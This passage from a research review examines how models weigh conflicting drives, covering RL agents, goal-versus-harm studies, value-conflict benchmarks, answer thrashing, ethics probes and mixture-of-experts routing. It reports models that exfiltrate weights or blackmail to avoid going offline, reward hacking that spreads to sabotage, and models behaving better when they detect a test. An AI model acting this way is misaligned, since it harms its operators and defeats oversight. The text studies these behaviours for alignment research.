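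*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* examines channels closer to the network's output, some of which push the mouse in a particular direction. When the values in channel 121 are high, the mouse goes up. With the cheese in its training region, the way to the cheese was up in 99.5% of mazes where the channel's total at the decision square was high. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went up in 95% of mazes with a high total, but up led to the cheese in only 39% of them and to the corner in the rest. Setting the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52%.

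The post's hypothesis is that many such components each add weight to an action, and the last layers sum these weights and select the action with the highest total. This is close to a weighted sum. But channel 121 adds weight to moving up whether the cheese or the corner is in that direction, so it doesn't belong to either drive. If the network has separate drives, they are separate only at an earlier stage.

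### Several targets in the same channels

Researchers later looked for separate targets in a network trained on Heist, a game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. They used a smaller network than the maze studies did, with five convolutional layers instead of 15.

They first placed each of the four objects in turn at the end of the same corridor and compared the network's signals. The same channels were active for every object, at different levels, which suggests that the targets did not each have their own channel. As the agent moved along the corridor, the signals for different objects rose and fell almost in parallel, with average correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 in the two layers they examined.

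The researchers then removed the locks and put each object in a different arm of a cross-shaped maze. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time. When they added 4.8 to every number in one layer, it took the green key first 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 instead made it take the red key first 52% of the time.

This shift raises every channel by the same amount, so it contains no information about which object to seek. It can still select the green key if the overall level of the signals marks the current target. In an ordinary game, strongly negative values cover the areas the agent hasn't visited yet, and they rise toward zero as it collects each object. Raising all the values makes the signals resemble those from later in the game, when the blue key is already gone. The researchers were unsure why lowering the values leads the agent to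 the red key, and this account doesn't explain it.

These results are evidence against every drive having its own channel. In this network, a pull toward the green key is a level of activity in channels that also serve the other targets, so deleting a channel would not remove that pull alone. Such a network can still have drives, but researchers can't count them by counting channels. To check whether separate channels were hidden in a mixture, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which split a network's signals into simpler components. These components also responded to several objects, at different levels of activity.

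The four targets, however, do not conflict the way speed and caution do. The agent needed the blue key before the green one in training, so taking it first in a maze without locks may be a leftover habit. Langosco and colleagues saw something similar in an agent that needed keys to open chests. When keys became plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chests, although half were useless. The Heist results would also fit a single agent whose utility function takes the stage of the game as an input. The uniform shift would then change which stage the agent acts on.

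The Heist results come from one small network in one game, mostly at a single point in its training. Some of the shifts pushed its signals outside their normal range, so the network may not switch targets the same way when nobody interferes.

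## How language models weigh conflicting values

The maze experiments couldn't show whether a network adds opposing pulls or follows only the stronger one. Researchers have a better chance of finding out with language models, because they can describe hundreds of conflicts to the same model in words and use its logits to measure how strongly it favours each answer. If the model has one stable trade-off, it should give up the same amount of one value for a given gain in another, whatever form the question takes.

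### Adding goals and harms

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) tests Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on conflicts in which it can preserve an assigned goal only by doing harm. The 14 goals range from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths. The 18 harms range from delaying non-urgent help by ten minutes to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die. Pairing every goal with every harm gives 252 conflicts.

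They first measured how much each goal and each harm mattered separately. The model compared pairs of goals, choosing which would be worse to lose, and pairs of harms, choosing which would be worse to commit. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a number *u* such that

*P*(*i* is worse than *j*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*u*ⱼ − *u*ᵢ))

For example, if closing a hospital is 2 units above missing a deadline on the scale, the model should call the closure the worse loss 88% of the time. One scale for goals and one for harms fit these comparisons, correctly ordering 99% of goal pairs and 98% of harm pairs.

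In the conflicts themselves, the model answered A or B at once, without first writing out any reasoning. The researchers took the logit of the harmful answer minus the logit of the refusal, and averaged this margin over ten versions of the question with different wordings and orders. They predicted it with the formula

*D* = *a* + *bG* − *cH*

where *D* is the margin, *G* is the goal's importance, *H* is the harm's severity, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to other conflicts. If *b* is 3, a goal that is one unit more important raises the margin by 3, whether the harm is a false status message or blackmail.

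| Basis of the prediction | Variance explained in unseen conflicts |
|---|---|
| Goal importance only | 23% |
| Harm severity only | 30% |
| Both, added | 56% |
| Both, with an adjustment for each category of harm | 59% |
| A separate effect for each goal and each harm, added | 81% |
| The same, with an interaction between goals and harms | 89% |

The sum works almost as well for a goal or harm that the researchers left out of the fitting. This is close to what a weighted sum predicts for a new combination of two incentives, but the fit is not exact. The rise from 56% to 81% means that some goals and harms count for more or less in a conflict than the direct comparisons suggest. The further rise to 89% means that a goal's effect depends somewhat on which harm it is paired with.

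These results are weaker evidence against competition between drives. Suppose one drive raises the logit of the harmful answer and another raises the logit of the refusal. The margin is the difference between the two logits, so the drives' effects on it add up even if the model follows only the stronger drive. Only a third option that partly satisfies both drives, like the robot's walking pace, could distinguish the two views, and these conflicts don't include one.

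The results are evidence against a veto on whole categories of harm. Jaipersaud and Creager note that some people refuse to trade certain values, such as a human life, for any amount of money. Safety training might similarly give a model an absolute aversion to deception or coercion. But adjusting for the category of harm added only three percentage points. A veto could still apply to an individual harm, in which case the margin for that harm should stay well below zero however important the goal is.

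### The same conflict in other forms

The researchers next tested whether the model would act on its answer. After answering A or B, it had to call one of two tools, one for carrying out the harm and one for declining. The researchers also inserted answers themselves to measure the effect of each. The model called the harmful tool about 98% of the time after an inserted harmful answer and about 3% of the time after an inserted refusal.

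This consistency is weak evidence of a stable preference, because it held even for answers the model would rarely have given. Details of the conflict barely improved predictions of which tool the model would call. Once a letter was in the transcript, the model mostly followed it and hardly weighed the goal against the harm again.

Jaipersaud and Creager then put 94 of the conflicts into short fictional scenarios. When the model still answered A or B, its margins fell by a roughly constant amount, following the line 1.10*D* − 7.53, where *D* is the original margin. A margin of 0, or even odds, would become about −7.5, making refusal nearly 1,900 times as likely as harm. The order of the conflicts changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean an identical order. A weighted sum can account for this if the story adds a fixed amount in favor of refusal.

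Changing the form of the reply had a large effect too. The table also includes three settings in which the model handles a simulated mailbox. The figures for refusal and for neither outcome follow from the rates that Jaipersaud and Creager report.

| Setting | Harmful action | Refusal | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario, answer A or B | 38% | 62% | – |
| Scenario, reply in a sentence | 48% | 44% | 8% |
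| Scenario, tool call | 74% | 13% | 13% |
| Mailbox, harmful action named | 45% | 32% | 23% |
| Mailbox, messages open | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| Mailbox, messages unopened | 3% | 13% | 84% |

In one conflict, the model could avoid ten minutes offline only by sending its company's proprietary model weights to an unauthorised outsider. It gave the harmful answer a probability of 84% without a story and below 0.1% with one. But when the model described its next step in a sentence, it chose to send the weights in all ten replies, as it did in all ten tool calls.

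No fixed trade-off between staying online and protecting the weights can produce all these results. A single agent's utility function could depend on the form of the reply, but then a trade-off measured in one form wouldn't predict choices in another. Part of the difference may come from what the model notices, since the A-or-B question restates the action as a transfer to an unauthorised party, while in the other two forms the model has to infer this from the story. That can't explain the gap between sentence replies and tool calls, because neither form restates the harm.

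### Deadlock or unfinished search

Each mailbox contains eight messages, and the model makes one tool call per turn. The first setting has all the messages open and includes a note that the harmful action is the only way to preserve the goal. The second has no note. In the third, the model must also find and open the messages.

In the third setting, 84% of runs ended without a resolution. Unfinished search explains most of them better than a deadlock in which the pull of the goal and the aversion to harm cancel out. Only 15 of the 1,880 runs reached the limit of 16 calls, so the model almost always ended the task itself. In the unresolved run that Jaipersaud and Creager print, the model listed the inbox, opened one message unrelated to the conflict, and reported that no action was needed. It had never read what threatened its goal or how the harmful action would help.

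Unresolved runs were most common when the model had to discover the conflict and least common when the note spelled it out. This also suggests that deadlock was not the cause, since a deadlock should be most common where the conflict is plainest.

Search can't explain the 42% in the second setting, where the model was given all the facts. It may have failed to infer which action would preserve the goal, or it may have looked for another option, since "neither" includes passing the decision to someone else and taking a safe alternative. Some of these runs could be deadlocks. The 42% is also the least certain figure, because one researcher agreed with the automated judge on only six of the ten runs he checked in that setting.

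If conflict causes some of the unresolved runs, those runs should cluster where the two opposing pulls are about equally strong. Researchers could look for this in runs where the model had read all the relevant messages. They would also need to examine the refusals. A system with vetoes does nothing when it is deadlocked, and in these scenarios doing nothing means losing the goal, so a judge might count a deadlock as a refusal.

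### One ranking of outcomes

Jaipersaud and Creager needed separate scales for goals and harms. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether one scale could cover outcomes as different as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. They had 23 models repeatedly choose the better of two outcomes from a set of 500, and showed each pair in both orders.

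They gave each outcome an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², so that

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the first outcome 84% of the time.

This description became more accurate as models grew. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle, compared with a quarter for random answers. The utility of a lottery also came closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes. In open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

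Such coherence counts against a majority vote among drives, which can produce circular preferences. It fits a weighted sum and a single agent equally well, because both can produce one utility function. It doesn't rule out vetoes, which can leave an agent with no preference between two options, because the models had to choose anyway.

The fitted utilities also imply how much of one outcome a model would trade for another. GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although it may deny such preferences when asked directly. Its rankings were similar across seven languages and after long stretches of unrelated programming text. The stories in the goal-harm study changed answers much more, perhaps because they described the decision itself.

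Several researchers have found that such answers are less stable than they look. Jaipersaud and Creager cite studies in which the labels and order of the options changed a model's answers, and others in which forced choices differed substantially from what the model wrote freely. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments with different average returns and risks. All were averse to risk and ranked investments consistently. But moving an option to another position could change how much the model valued it, and adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the original two could change how strongly the model preferred one of them.

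If the model combined its values in a fixed weighted sum, the third investment would have no effect. Bargaining between drives might produce one, but neither caution nor the desire for higher returns could use a bad investment as a threat. Rescaling is a more plausible cause. The bad investment may have stretched the scale on which a drive compares options, as the flooded stairwell did for the speed drive. The changes rarely altered the ranking and would affect choices mainly when two options were nearly tied.

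Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether these utilities affect anything besides the choices used to measure them. They fitted utilities for seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted unseen choices with 94.4% accuracy. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model that if its work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked high or low.

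Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work written for the higher-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because work written under an instruction stressing the importance of doing well won 76.8% of comparisons. The stakes could also lower quality, since work whose success would fund something generally harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no sponsor.

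A goal of the whole system should predict behaviour across situations, and these utilities failed to predict effort. A single agent could choose outcomes by one set of values and have a separate commitment to work equally well whatever the reward. But that commitment would be another goal, which the utilities fitted to the choices don't include.

### Opposed human values

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, started from Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle with opposed values on opposite sides. They wrote three scenarios for each of 12 opposed pairs. In one, a government proposes total surveillance to prevent terrorism, which sets security against self-direction. Ten models answered 1,440 questions based on the scenarios, and GPT-4o rated how strongly each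 answer expressed a value on a scale from 1 to 6.

The models prioritised values differently in these conflicts than in a standard questionnaire that presents values without conflict. Relative to the other values, tradition rose by an average of 0.78 points and benevolence by 0.64, and both rose in all ten models. Conformity fell by an average of 0.99 points, with declines in nine of the ten. Random noise is an unlikely explanation because the models mostly shifted in the same direction. Using the questionnaire to infer trade-offs would therefore mispredict what the models favour in a conflict.

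Zhang and colleagues also had the models argue for one side or the other. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, arguing for a value raised its score relative to the neutral answer, and arguing against it lowered the score. This is weaker evidence about the models' own trade-offs, because a model can argue for a value without changing how it weighs that value itself. In the *ANIMASK* experiments, assigned roles had only a limited influence on what models decided.

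When told to choose immediately and without compromise, all ten models gave security more priority and hedonism less. It's unclear whether the urgency or the ban on compromise caused the change.

When prompts invited criticism of a value, all ten models gave negative answers about six values, including power and tradition, but their answers about self-direction and universalism stayed neutral or favourable on balance. Most of the models still gave self-direction a lower priority under pressure, so the lack of negative answers about it is only weak evidence of a veto. A context-sensitive agent, or a weighted sum whose weights change with the context, fits these findings better than a veto or one fixed set of weights.

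According to Jaipersaud and Creager, *Generative value conflicts reveal LLM priorities* (Liu, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) similarly shows that a model's priorities shift between multiple-choice questions and open-ended replies. This too is evidence against the idea that a model gives each value a fixed weight.

### Tests for unranked options

None of these studies directly tested whether a model's own preferences are incomplete. Mazeika and colleagues treat the fact that larger models are more decisive as a sign that their preferences are more complete, but an agent that can't rank two options still has to pick one in a forced choice. Buchanan and Foster measure completeness as the probability that the model answers with one of the available letters rather than some other word, which can't detect incomplete preferences either.

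An example from Mazeika and colleagues comes closest to testing a small bonus. When GPT-4o chose between a car and $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. They interpret the constant "A" as indifference, and found that counting such answers as ties made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

A gap in the model's ranking could produce the same answers as indifference. An offer of $3,100 would help to tell the two apart, because an indifferent model should then prefer the money, but a model with a gap would still rank neither option above the other. The amounts that Mazeika and colleagues report are too far apart to show the difference.

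When wording or order changes a language model's choice, the model's ranking of the options may be incomplete, with the presentation filling the gap, or it may be complete in each context but change with the presentation. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) points out that people's preferences change systematically with how the options are presented, so random fluctuation around a complete ranking can't fully explain the changes. The same applies to language models that favour whichever option comes first.

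Letting a model answer "can't decide" may not reveal gaps in its preferences. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a set of preferences that left some bundles of goods unranked. Two models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they answered every matching question correctly when the preferences did settle it. The models were reasoning about preferences given in the prompt, but a model that rarely answers "can't decide" there might not do so when its own preferences have gaps.

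The studies also didn't vary which option the model already had, which is different from swapping the order of the options. Researchers could tell a model that it owns the car and offer it $3,000 in exchange, then start over, telling it that it has the $3,000 and offering it the car. A model with vetoes would keep what it had both times, but so might one that had learned people's reluctance to part with their belongings.

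## Conflict visible in a model's reasoning

The value trade-offs in the previous section came from models' final choices. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and in rare cases that text switches back and forth between two answers. Such text could show conflicting drives more directly, but only if what a model writes about a conflict matches what happens inside the network.

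### Working out 24 and writing 48

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes a behaviour the company calls answer thrashing. During training, the model sometimes worked out one answer, wrote another, remarked on the mismatch and then did the same thing again. In the printed example, it had to find the area of a triangle. It reached the equation −½*S* = −12, which gives *S* = 24, but it wrote 48. It added, "I keep writing 48 by accident," and later attributed the error to a demon and possessed fingers. In its final reply, it derived 24 correctly again but gave the area as 48.

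Anthropic often saw this on problems with a wrong answer key. In this case, training had rewarded the model more for 48 than for the correct answer, 24. That made the model more likely to answer this problem with 48, even though its calculation still led to 24.

Evidence from inside the network supports this explanation. Anthropic used an attribution graph, which estimates which internal features contributed to an output, and traced the answer to a feature that promotes writing "48" and was already active while the model was processing the problem statement. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another network's internal signals in words. For part of the problem statement, the oracle described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. The wrong answer therefore seems to have been present before the model began any calculation. However,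 both findings come from a single transcript, and an oracle's descriptions can be wrong.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, also describes thrashing over variable names in code, so wrong answer keys are not the only cause. It suggests that memorised sequences of any kind can produce thrashing. Anthropic estimates that it occurs in about one training transcript in 10,000, around 70% less often than in Opus 4.6, which would put the older model's rate at about one in 3,000. Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the right answer, but occasionally it gave up and returned something empty, such as a blank list. Anthropic doesn't expect to see thrashing at an appreciable rate outside training.

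It is hard to tell whether the behaviour persists in later models, because Anthropic measures something broader when it monitors their training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 counts transcripts in which the model commits to an answer and then changes its mind at least ten times. These never exceeded 4% of transcripts, whereas sustained uncertainty of this kind had passed 10% early in the training of Opus 4.8. In one example, Opus 4.8 repeatedly said its choice of host names for a program was final, then reopened the question. Anthropic reports that such uncertainty became rarer by the end of training, although nobody had penalised the model for writing about it. Mythos 5 was not unusually uncertain but had more outbursts of frustration, and Anthropic is still unsure of the root cause.

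Much of this may be ordinary indecision. In one transcript, Opus 5 switched 30 times between 1/3 and 2/5 on a probability problem. It had found an argument for each answer, since 2/5 used more of the problem's setup, while 1/3 treated the problem as better defined. In the triangle problem, by contrast, the calculation supported only 24. The 4% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often Opus 5 thrashes.

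### A drive, a habit or a story

The triangle transcript can look like a struggle between a drive toward the rewarded answer and a drive toward the correct one. Training rewarded 48, and the push toward that answer has its own source inside the network. The blank lists also resemble Minsky's principle of non-compromise, under which a lasting conflict leads to some third action.

But a model trying to earn the reward could have written 48 and made up a derivation. Opus 4.6 kept correcting itself instead. The push toward 48 also seems tied to one problem, and it produces one particular number. Thrashing over variable names is even harder to explain by a second goal, because it is unclear what the unwanted name would achieve.

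The evidence better fits a model with one goal, answering correctly, and a memorised output that interferes with it. Similarly, someone who has recently moved house may write their old postcode on a form, cross it out and write it again, without wanting to live at the old address. This account explains why the "48" feature was active so early, why thrashing also affects variable names, and why the model usually recovers.

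The oracle's description fits this account less well, because "the standard answer is 48" sounds like a false belief about the problem. Researchers could test whether the model has a false belief or only a habit by asking for three times the area, which is 72. A model that believed the area was 48 should answer 144, while one that only had a habit of writing 48 should still write 48.

A habit of writing 48 might count as a very narrow drive. If so, the model can switch between 48 and 24 without any change in which drive is in control. If the logit for 48 is 1 higher than for 24, and the model samples between the two in proportion to their probabilities, it writes 48 about 73% of the time and 24 otherwise. But the example shows little about how drives combine, because the model can't compromise. An answer of 36 would satisfy neither side, just as the mouse in the maze can't take a path between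 two corridors.

The transcript is more reliable about what went wrong than about why. The model correctly wrote that it kept putting down 48 after working out 24, but its explanations, a demon and possessed fingers, were false. It may have had no way of knowing about the wrong answer key. People often apologise for typing mistakes, and a feature related to such apologies was active in many of the thrashing transcripts. The model may therefore have been describing its error the way people describe slips, regardless of the cause.

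The signs of distress also appear in the model's internal signals. Anthropic averaged these signals in Mythos Preview over 40 cases of thrashing. Signals associated with words such as "stubborn" and "outraged" jumped when the model first wrote the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed, and returned to normal when it recovered. Signals for "calm" and "content" did the opposite.

But such signals are poor evidence of conflicting drives, because they also appear without any conflict. Anthropic estimates that a feature for panic and anxiety was active in about 0.5% of Opus 4.6's reinforcement-learning episodes, more than ten times the likely rate of thrashing. Many of those episodes contained no expression of distress. A frustration feature was active when the model was stuck on an integral and its algebra led back to *I* = *I*. A signal for desperation built up as Mythos Preview tried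 847 times to get a result from a broken tool, which a single goal and a single obstacle are enough to explain.

### Probes that disagree

Researchers can also look for conflict without relying on what a model writes. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a network's internal signals. They trained a separate probe for each of five approaches to ethics, using scenarios from a benchmark called ETHICS. To measure conflict, they compared the probe for deontology, which judges actions by rules, with the probe for utilitarianism, which judges them by consequences:

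*C* = |*p*_d − *p*_u| × min(*c*_d, *c*_u)

where *C* is the conflict score, *p*_d and *p*_u are the probabilities given by the two probes, and *c*_d and *c*_u are the probes' confidence. A probe's confidence is twice the distance of its probability from 0.5. If the probes give 0.9 and 0.2, their confidence is 0.8 and 0.6, so the score is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If the second probe gives 0.45 instead, the score falls to 0.045, because that probe is nearly undecided.

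The researchers selected scenarios from the top and bottom quarters of the scores and had the model answer each one ten times. They used entropy to measure how much the choices varied for each scenario. Entropy is zero if all ten choices agree and highest if they split evenly.

| Model | Correlation between conflict and varied choices | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.36 | 0.12 to 0.56 |
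| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.29 | 0.16 to 0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.32 | 0.07 to 0.53 |

Conflict was correlated with more varied choices in all three models, but the correlations account for only 8% to 13% of the variation. Leaving out the middle half of the scenarios also tends to make a correlation look stronger than it would be across all of them.

Follow-up tests by Xu and colleagues weaken the result further. When they reworded scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' new predictions correlated only weakly with the old ones, so the probes partly detect the benchmark's wording. Pushing the network's signals in the directions the probes had identified changed whether the model favoured option A or B, but didn't improve its ethical judgements. The researchers also hadn't controlled for difficulty, and a hard scenario could cause both the disagreement and the varied answers.

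The confidence term is also unreliable, because the probes remained confident on kinds of scenario they had not been trained on, even when they did badly. In Llama-3.3-70B, for example, the probe for commonsense morality was right about justice scenarios only 51% of the time, close to chance. Two probes may therefore confidently disagree only because one of them is wrong.

Even a solid correlation between conflict in a model's reasoning and variation in its choices would fit several views of how the model chooses. In a weighted sum, opposing pulls that nearly cancel leave the logits close together, so random sampling produces varied choices. A contest between drives of nearly equal strength could also produce varied choices, and so could a single agent that is nearly indifferent between the options.

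Comparing strong and weak conflicts would be more informative. Suppose one drive adds 5 to the logit margin and another subtracts 5, while in a weaker conflict they add and subtract 0.5. Both margins are zero, so a weighted sum predicts equally varied answers. If the answers varied more in the stronger conflict, a weighted sum would not fully explain them. Xu and colleagues recommend controlling for the margin to test whether conflict has a separate effect. If the effect disappeared under that control, the drives could still be in conflict, because in a weighted sum they influence the choice only through the margin.

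### Good behaviour in chats, sabotage in tasks

Two drives might never clash in the same piece of reasoning if each governs different settings. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, found such a split. Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the task as intended, for example by making a program exit before its tests can fail. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about such tricks, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training.

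The model learned to cheat. It also began doing things nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious people and trying to sabotage code. After the researchers gave it safety training with ordinary chat-like prompts, it behaved well in tests that resembled chats but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and acts over many steps.

If the model is described as a committee, learning to cheat strengthened a harmful drive, safety training strengthened a better one, and the setting determines which one controls its behavior. If it is described as a single agent, it has one policy that takes the setting as an input. The earlier formula, whose weight depends on context, fits both descriptions, so the split is not evidence for one over the other.

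In the study, cheating on code led to sabotage and to cooperation with malicious people, so these behaviours probably share a cause rather than following separate rules for separate settings. That cause can't simply be a drive to cheat, because when the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. This fits the persona account, in which cheating with permission is not a sign of bad character.

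More varied safety training also reduced the misbehaviour in agentic tasks. It might have weakened a harmful drive, or it might have taught the policy to behave well in more settings. Researchers could test this by giving the model safety training in a few agentic settings and testing it in very different ones. Better behaviour there would suggest that the training weakened a shared drive, since learning setting by setting should help only in similar settings. A model might also behave well in chats because it expects training to check its behaviour there, and a single goal would then explain both its good behaviour in chats and its misbehaviour in agentic tasks.

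Researchers can change which setting a network detects without changing the setting itself. In simulated conversations with Opus 4.6, Anthropic weakened an internal signal that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversation. Misbehaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with misuse and harmful instructions. Weakening random signals had much smaller effects. In three other tests, including one that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, misbehaviour stayed near zero. So some of the model's good behaviour depends on what the network detects about its situation.

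A similar experiment could make the reward-hacking model register an agentic task as a chat. If the sabotage stopped, that would show that the detected setting controls it, but not how many drives the model has. To find out, researchers would have to identify an internal signal that leads to sabotage in agentic tasks and look for it in chats. If the signal is also active in chats but something else outweighs it, the network contains two opposing drives. If the signal is absent from chats, a single policy that depends on the setting is the simpler description.

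## Whether expert routing decides between goals

A model that behaves well in chats and badly in agentic tasks might contain a switch that selects a different drive in each setting. Many large language models have a component that looks like such a switch. In these mixture-of-experts models, some layers consist of many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that activates a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). If the experts were rival drives, the router would determine which of them controls the model.

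### How a layer routes a token

The network represents each token as a list of numbers, its hidden state. When a hidden state *h* reaches the layer, three things happen:

1. The router multiplies *h* by a table of learned weights to get a score *r* for each expert.
2. It selects the *k* experts with the highest scores. The rest don't run.
3. The layer adds up the selected experts' outputs, weighted according to their scores.

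Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, write the output as

*y* = Σ *g*ⱼ *f*ⱼ(*h*), where *g*ⱼ = *e*^*r*ⱼ / Σ *e*^*r*ᵢ

Here *f*ⱼ(*h*) is the output of expert *j*, *g*ⱼ is its weight, and both sums include only the selected experts. Suppose a layer has four experts and selects two. An expert's output is really a long list of numbers, but one number is enough to show the arithmetic:

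| Expert | Score | Weight | Output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.73 | 3 | 2.19 |
| B | 1 | 0.27 | −1 | −0.27 |
| C | 0 | – | – | – |
| D | −1 | – | – | – |
| Layer | | 1 | | 1.92 |

Expert C has no influence, like a losing demon in Selfridge's program. But the layer mixes A and B, so if A served speed and B served caution, the layer would produce a weighted sum of the two drives. The router would give one drive sole control only if every expert it picked served that drive.

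Each layer routes each token separately. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from Alibaba, selects a set of 8 from 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, so it makes 4,800 of these selections in a reply of 100 tokens.

In the original mixture-of-experts design, the experts competed over training cases but not over goals, because they all had the same task of predicting the right answer. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (Do, Le and Tran, 2026) traces the design to a 1991 paper by Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton. In that system, the expert that best predicted a training case learned the most from it, and the router then sent that expert more cases of that kind.

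Many current training recipes discourage such concentration by penalising uneven use of experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, analyse a simplified penalty, which adds up the squared differences between each expert's average share and an equal share. With four experts, the penalty is 0.27 if their shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and zero if each has 25%. They prove that this penalty pushes the router to ignore whatever all the hidden states have in common. A drive that was always active, such as general caution, might be one of these common components, and would then be hard to detect from the router's choices.

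### What arbitration would require

For the router to arbitrate between goals, four things would have to be true:

- Different experts, or groups of experts, serve different ends.
- Routing changes when those ends conflict, compared with similar text in which they don't.
- Changing the routing alone changes which end the model pursues.
- The routing keeps favouring the same end from token to token, for long enough to carry out a course of action.

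A change in routing during a conflict would not show that the router decides between the goals. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick point out that the router's scores are a linear function of the hidden state, so tokens with similar hidden states activate similar experts. If earlier layers had already resolved the conflict, the result would be part of the hidden state and could affect the routing. Only an experiment that changes the routing can show whether the router makes the decision or reflects one already made.

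### The same few experts for every subject

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct challenge to the idea that experts have separate roles. They gave three models exam questions from 57 subjects, grouped into nine areas such as physics, law and the humanities. At the last token of each question, they recorded each expert's share of the routing weight, then averaged the shares within each area. They kept the experts that ranked among the top *k* in more than 80% of the areas. From these, they selected the experts with the best combinations of high average rank and steady rank, and called this group a standing committee.

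| Model | Experts per layer | Committee size | Committee's share of routing weight | Layers where it exceeds half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 | 1 to 3 | 14.5% to 44.0% | 0 of 16 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 1 to 4 | 20.4% to 70.5% | 10 of 26 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 1 to 5 | 14.2% to 67.0% | 5 of 48 |

These shares are large, since four experts out of 64 would get only 6% under an equal split. But the paper's own figures show the committee getting a majority of the routing weight in only 15 of the 90 layers, so the summary's claim that it consistently captures the majority is too strong.

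In OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the committee's members repeatedly processed words such as "which", "suppose" and "the", while many different experts processed specialised vocabulary. Despite its name, the committee does not involve bargaining. An expert that handles grammar in every subject can receive most of the routing weight without pushing the model toward any particular goal, so its dominance doesn't mean that one drive controls the model.

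Wang, Xu and colleagues also blocked the committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. In each of the three layers they highlight, blocking it cut the model's accuracy from 39% to between 3% and 12% and raised the share of unanswered questions from 3% to more than a third. If the committee served one goal and the other experts served another, blocking it should have made the model pursue the other goal. Instead, the model mostly lost the ability to answer. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare this with blocking random or equally active experts, so blocking other experts might cause a similar drop.

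### Specialists in mathematics and punctuation

Other researchers have found specialists. Do and colleagues looked for experts that were often active on mathematics questions, especially on the tokens that most affected the model's predictions. When they tripled the routing weight of the best-scoring expert in each of ten models, all ten improved on a sample of mathematics questions, by 3% to 45%.

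Boosting specialists doesn't always help. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, boosting 5 or 10 biology experts lowered biology accuracy from 76.4% to about 73.5%, while boosting 20 raised it to 78.7%. The main comparisons are with the original model, fine-tuning and another steering method. A comparison with randomly chosen experts would show how much of the gain depends on choosing specialists.

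Some experts have even narrower roles. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes one in OLMoE that completes the rules of role-playing games, for example by promoting "Damage Reduction" as the meaning of "DR". Others join word endings to stems or keep formatting valid.

Two accounts explain how such specialists can coexist with experts that serve every subject. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) find that a single expert handles unrelated concepts, but the sequence of experts a token passes through has a clearer meaning. A colon takes one path through Qwen3-30B-A3B when it introduces a list, another when it separates hours from minutes, and a third when it marks a data type in Python code. In GPT-OSS-20B, the English word "overseas" shares a path with two Chinese words for it.

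In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) study the neurons inside experts. In six models, they selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most to each of nine kinds of text, such as medical questions or code. Two samples of the same kind had 58% to 74% of these neurons in common, while different kinds had 15% to 24%. The specialised neurons were spread over experts that also served other subjects, though some experts held more than their share of the neurons for a subject and received more text on it.

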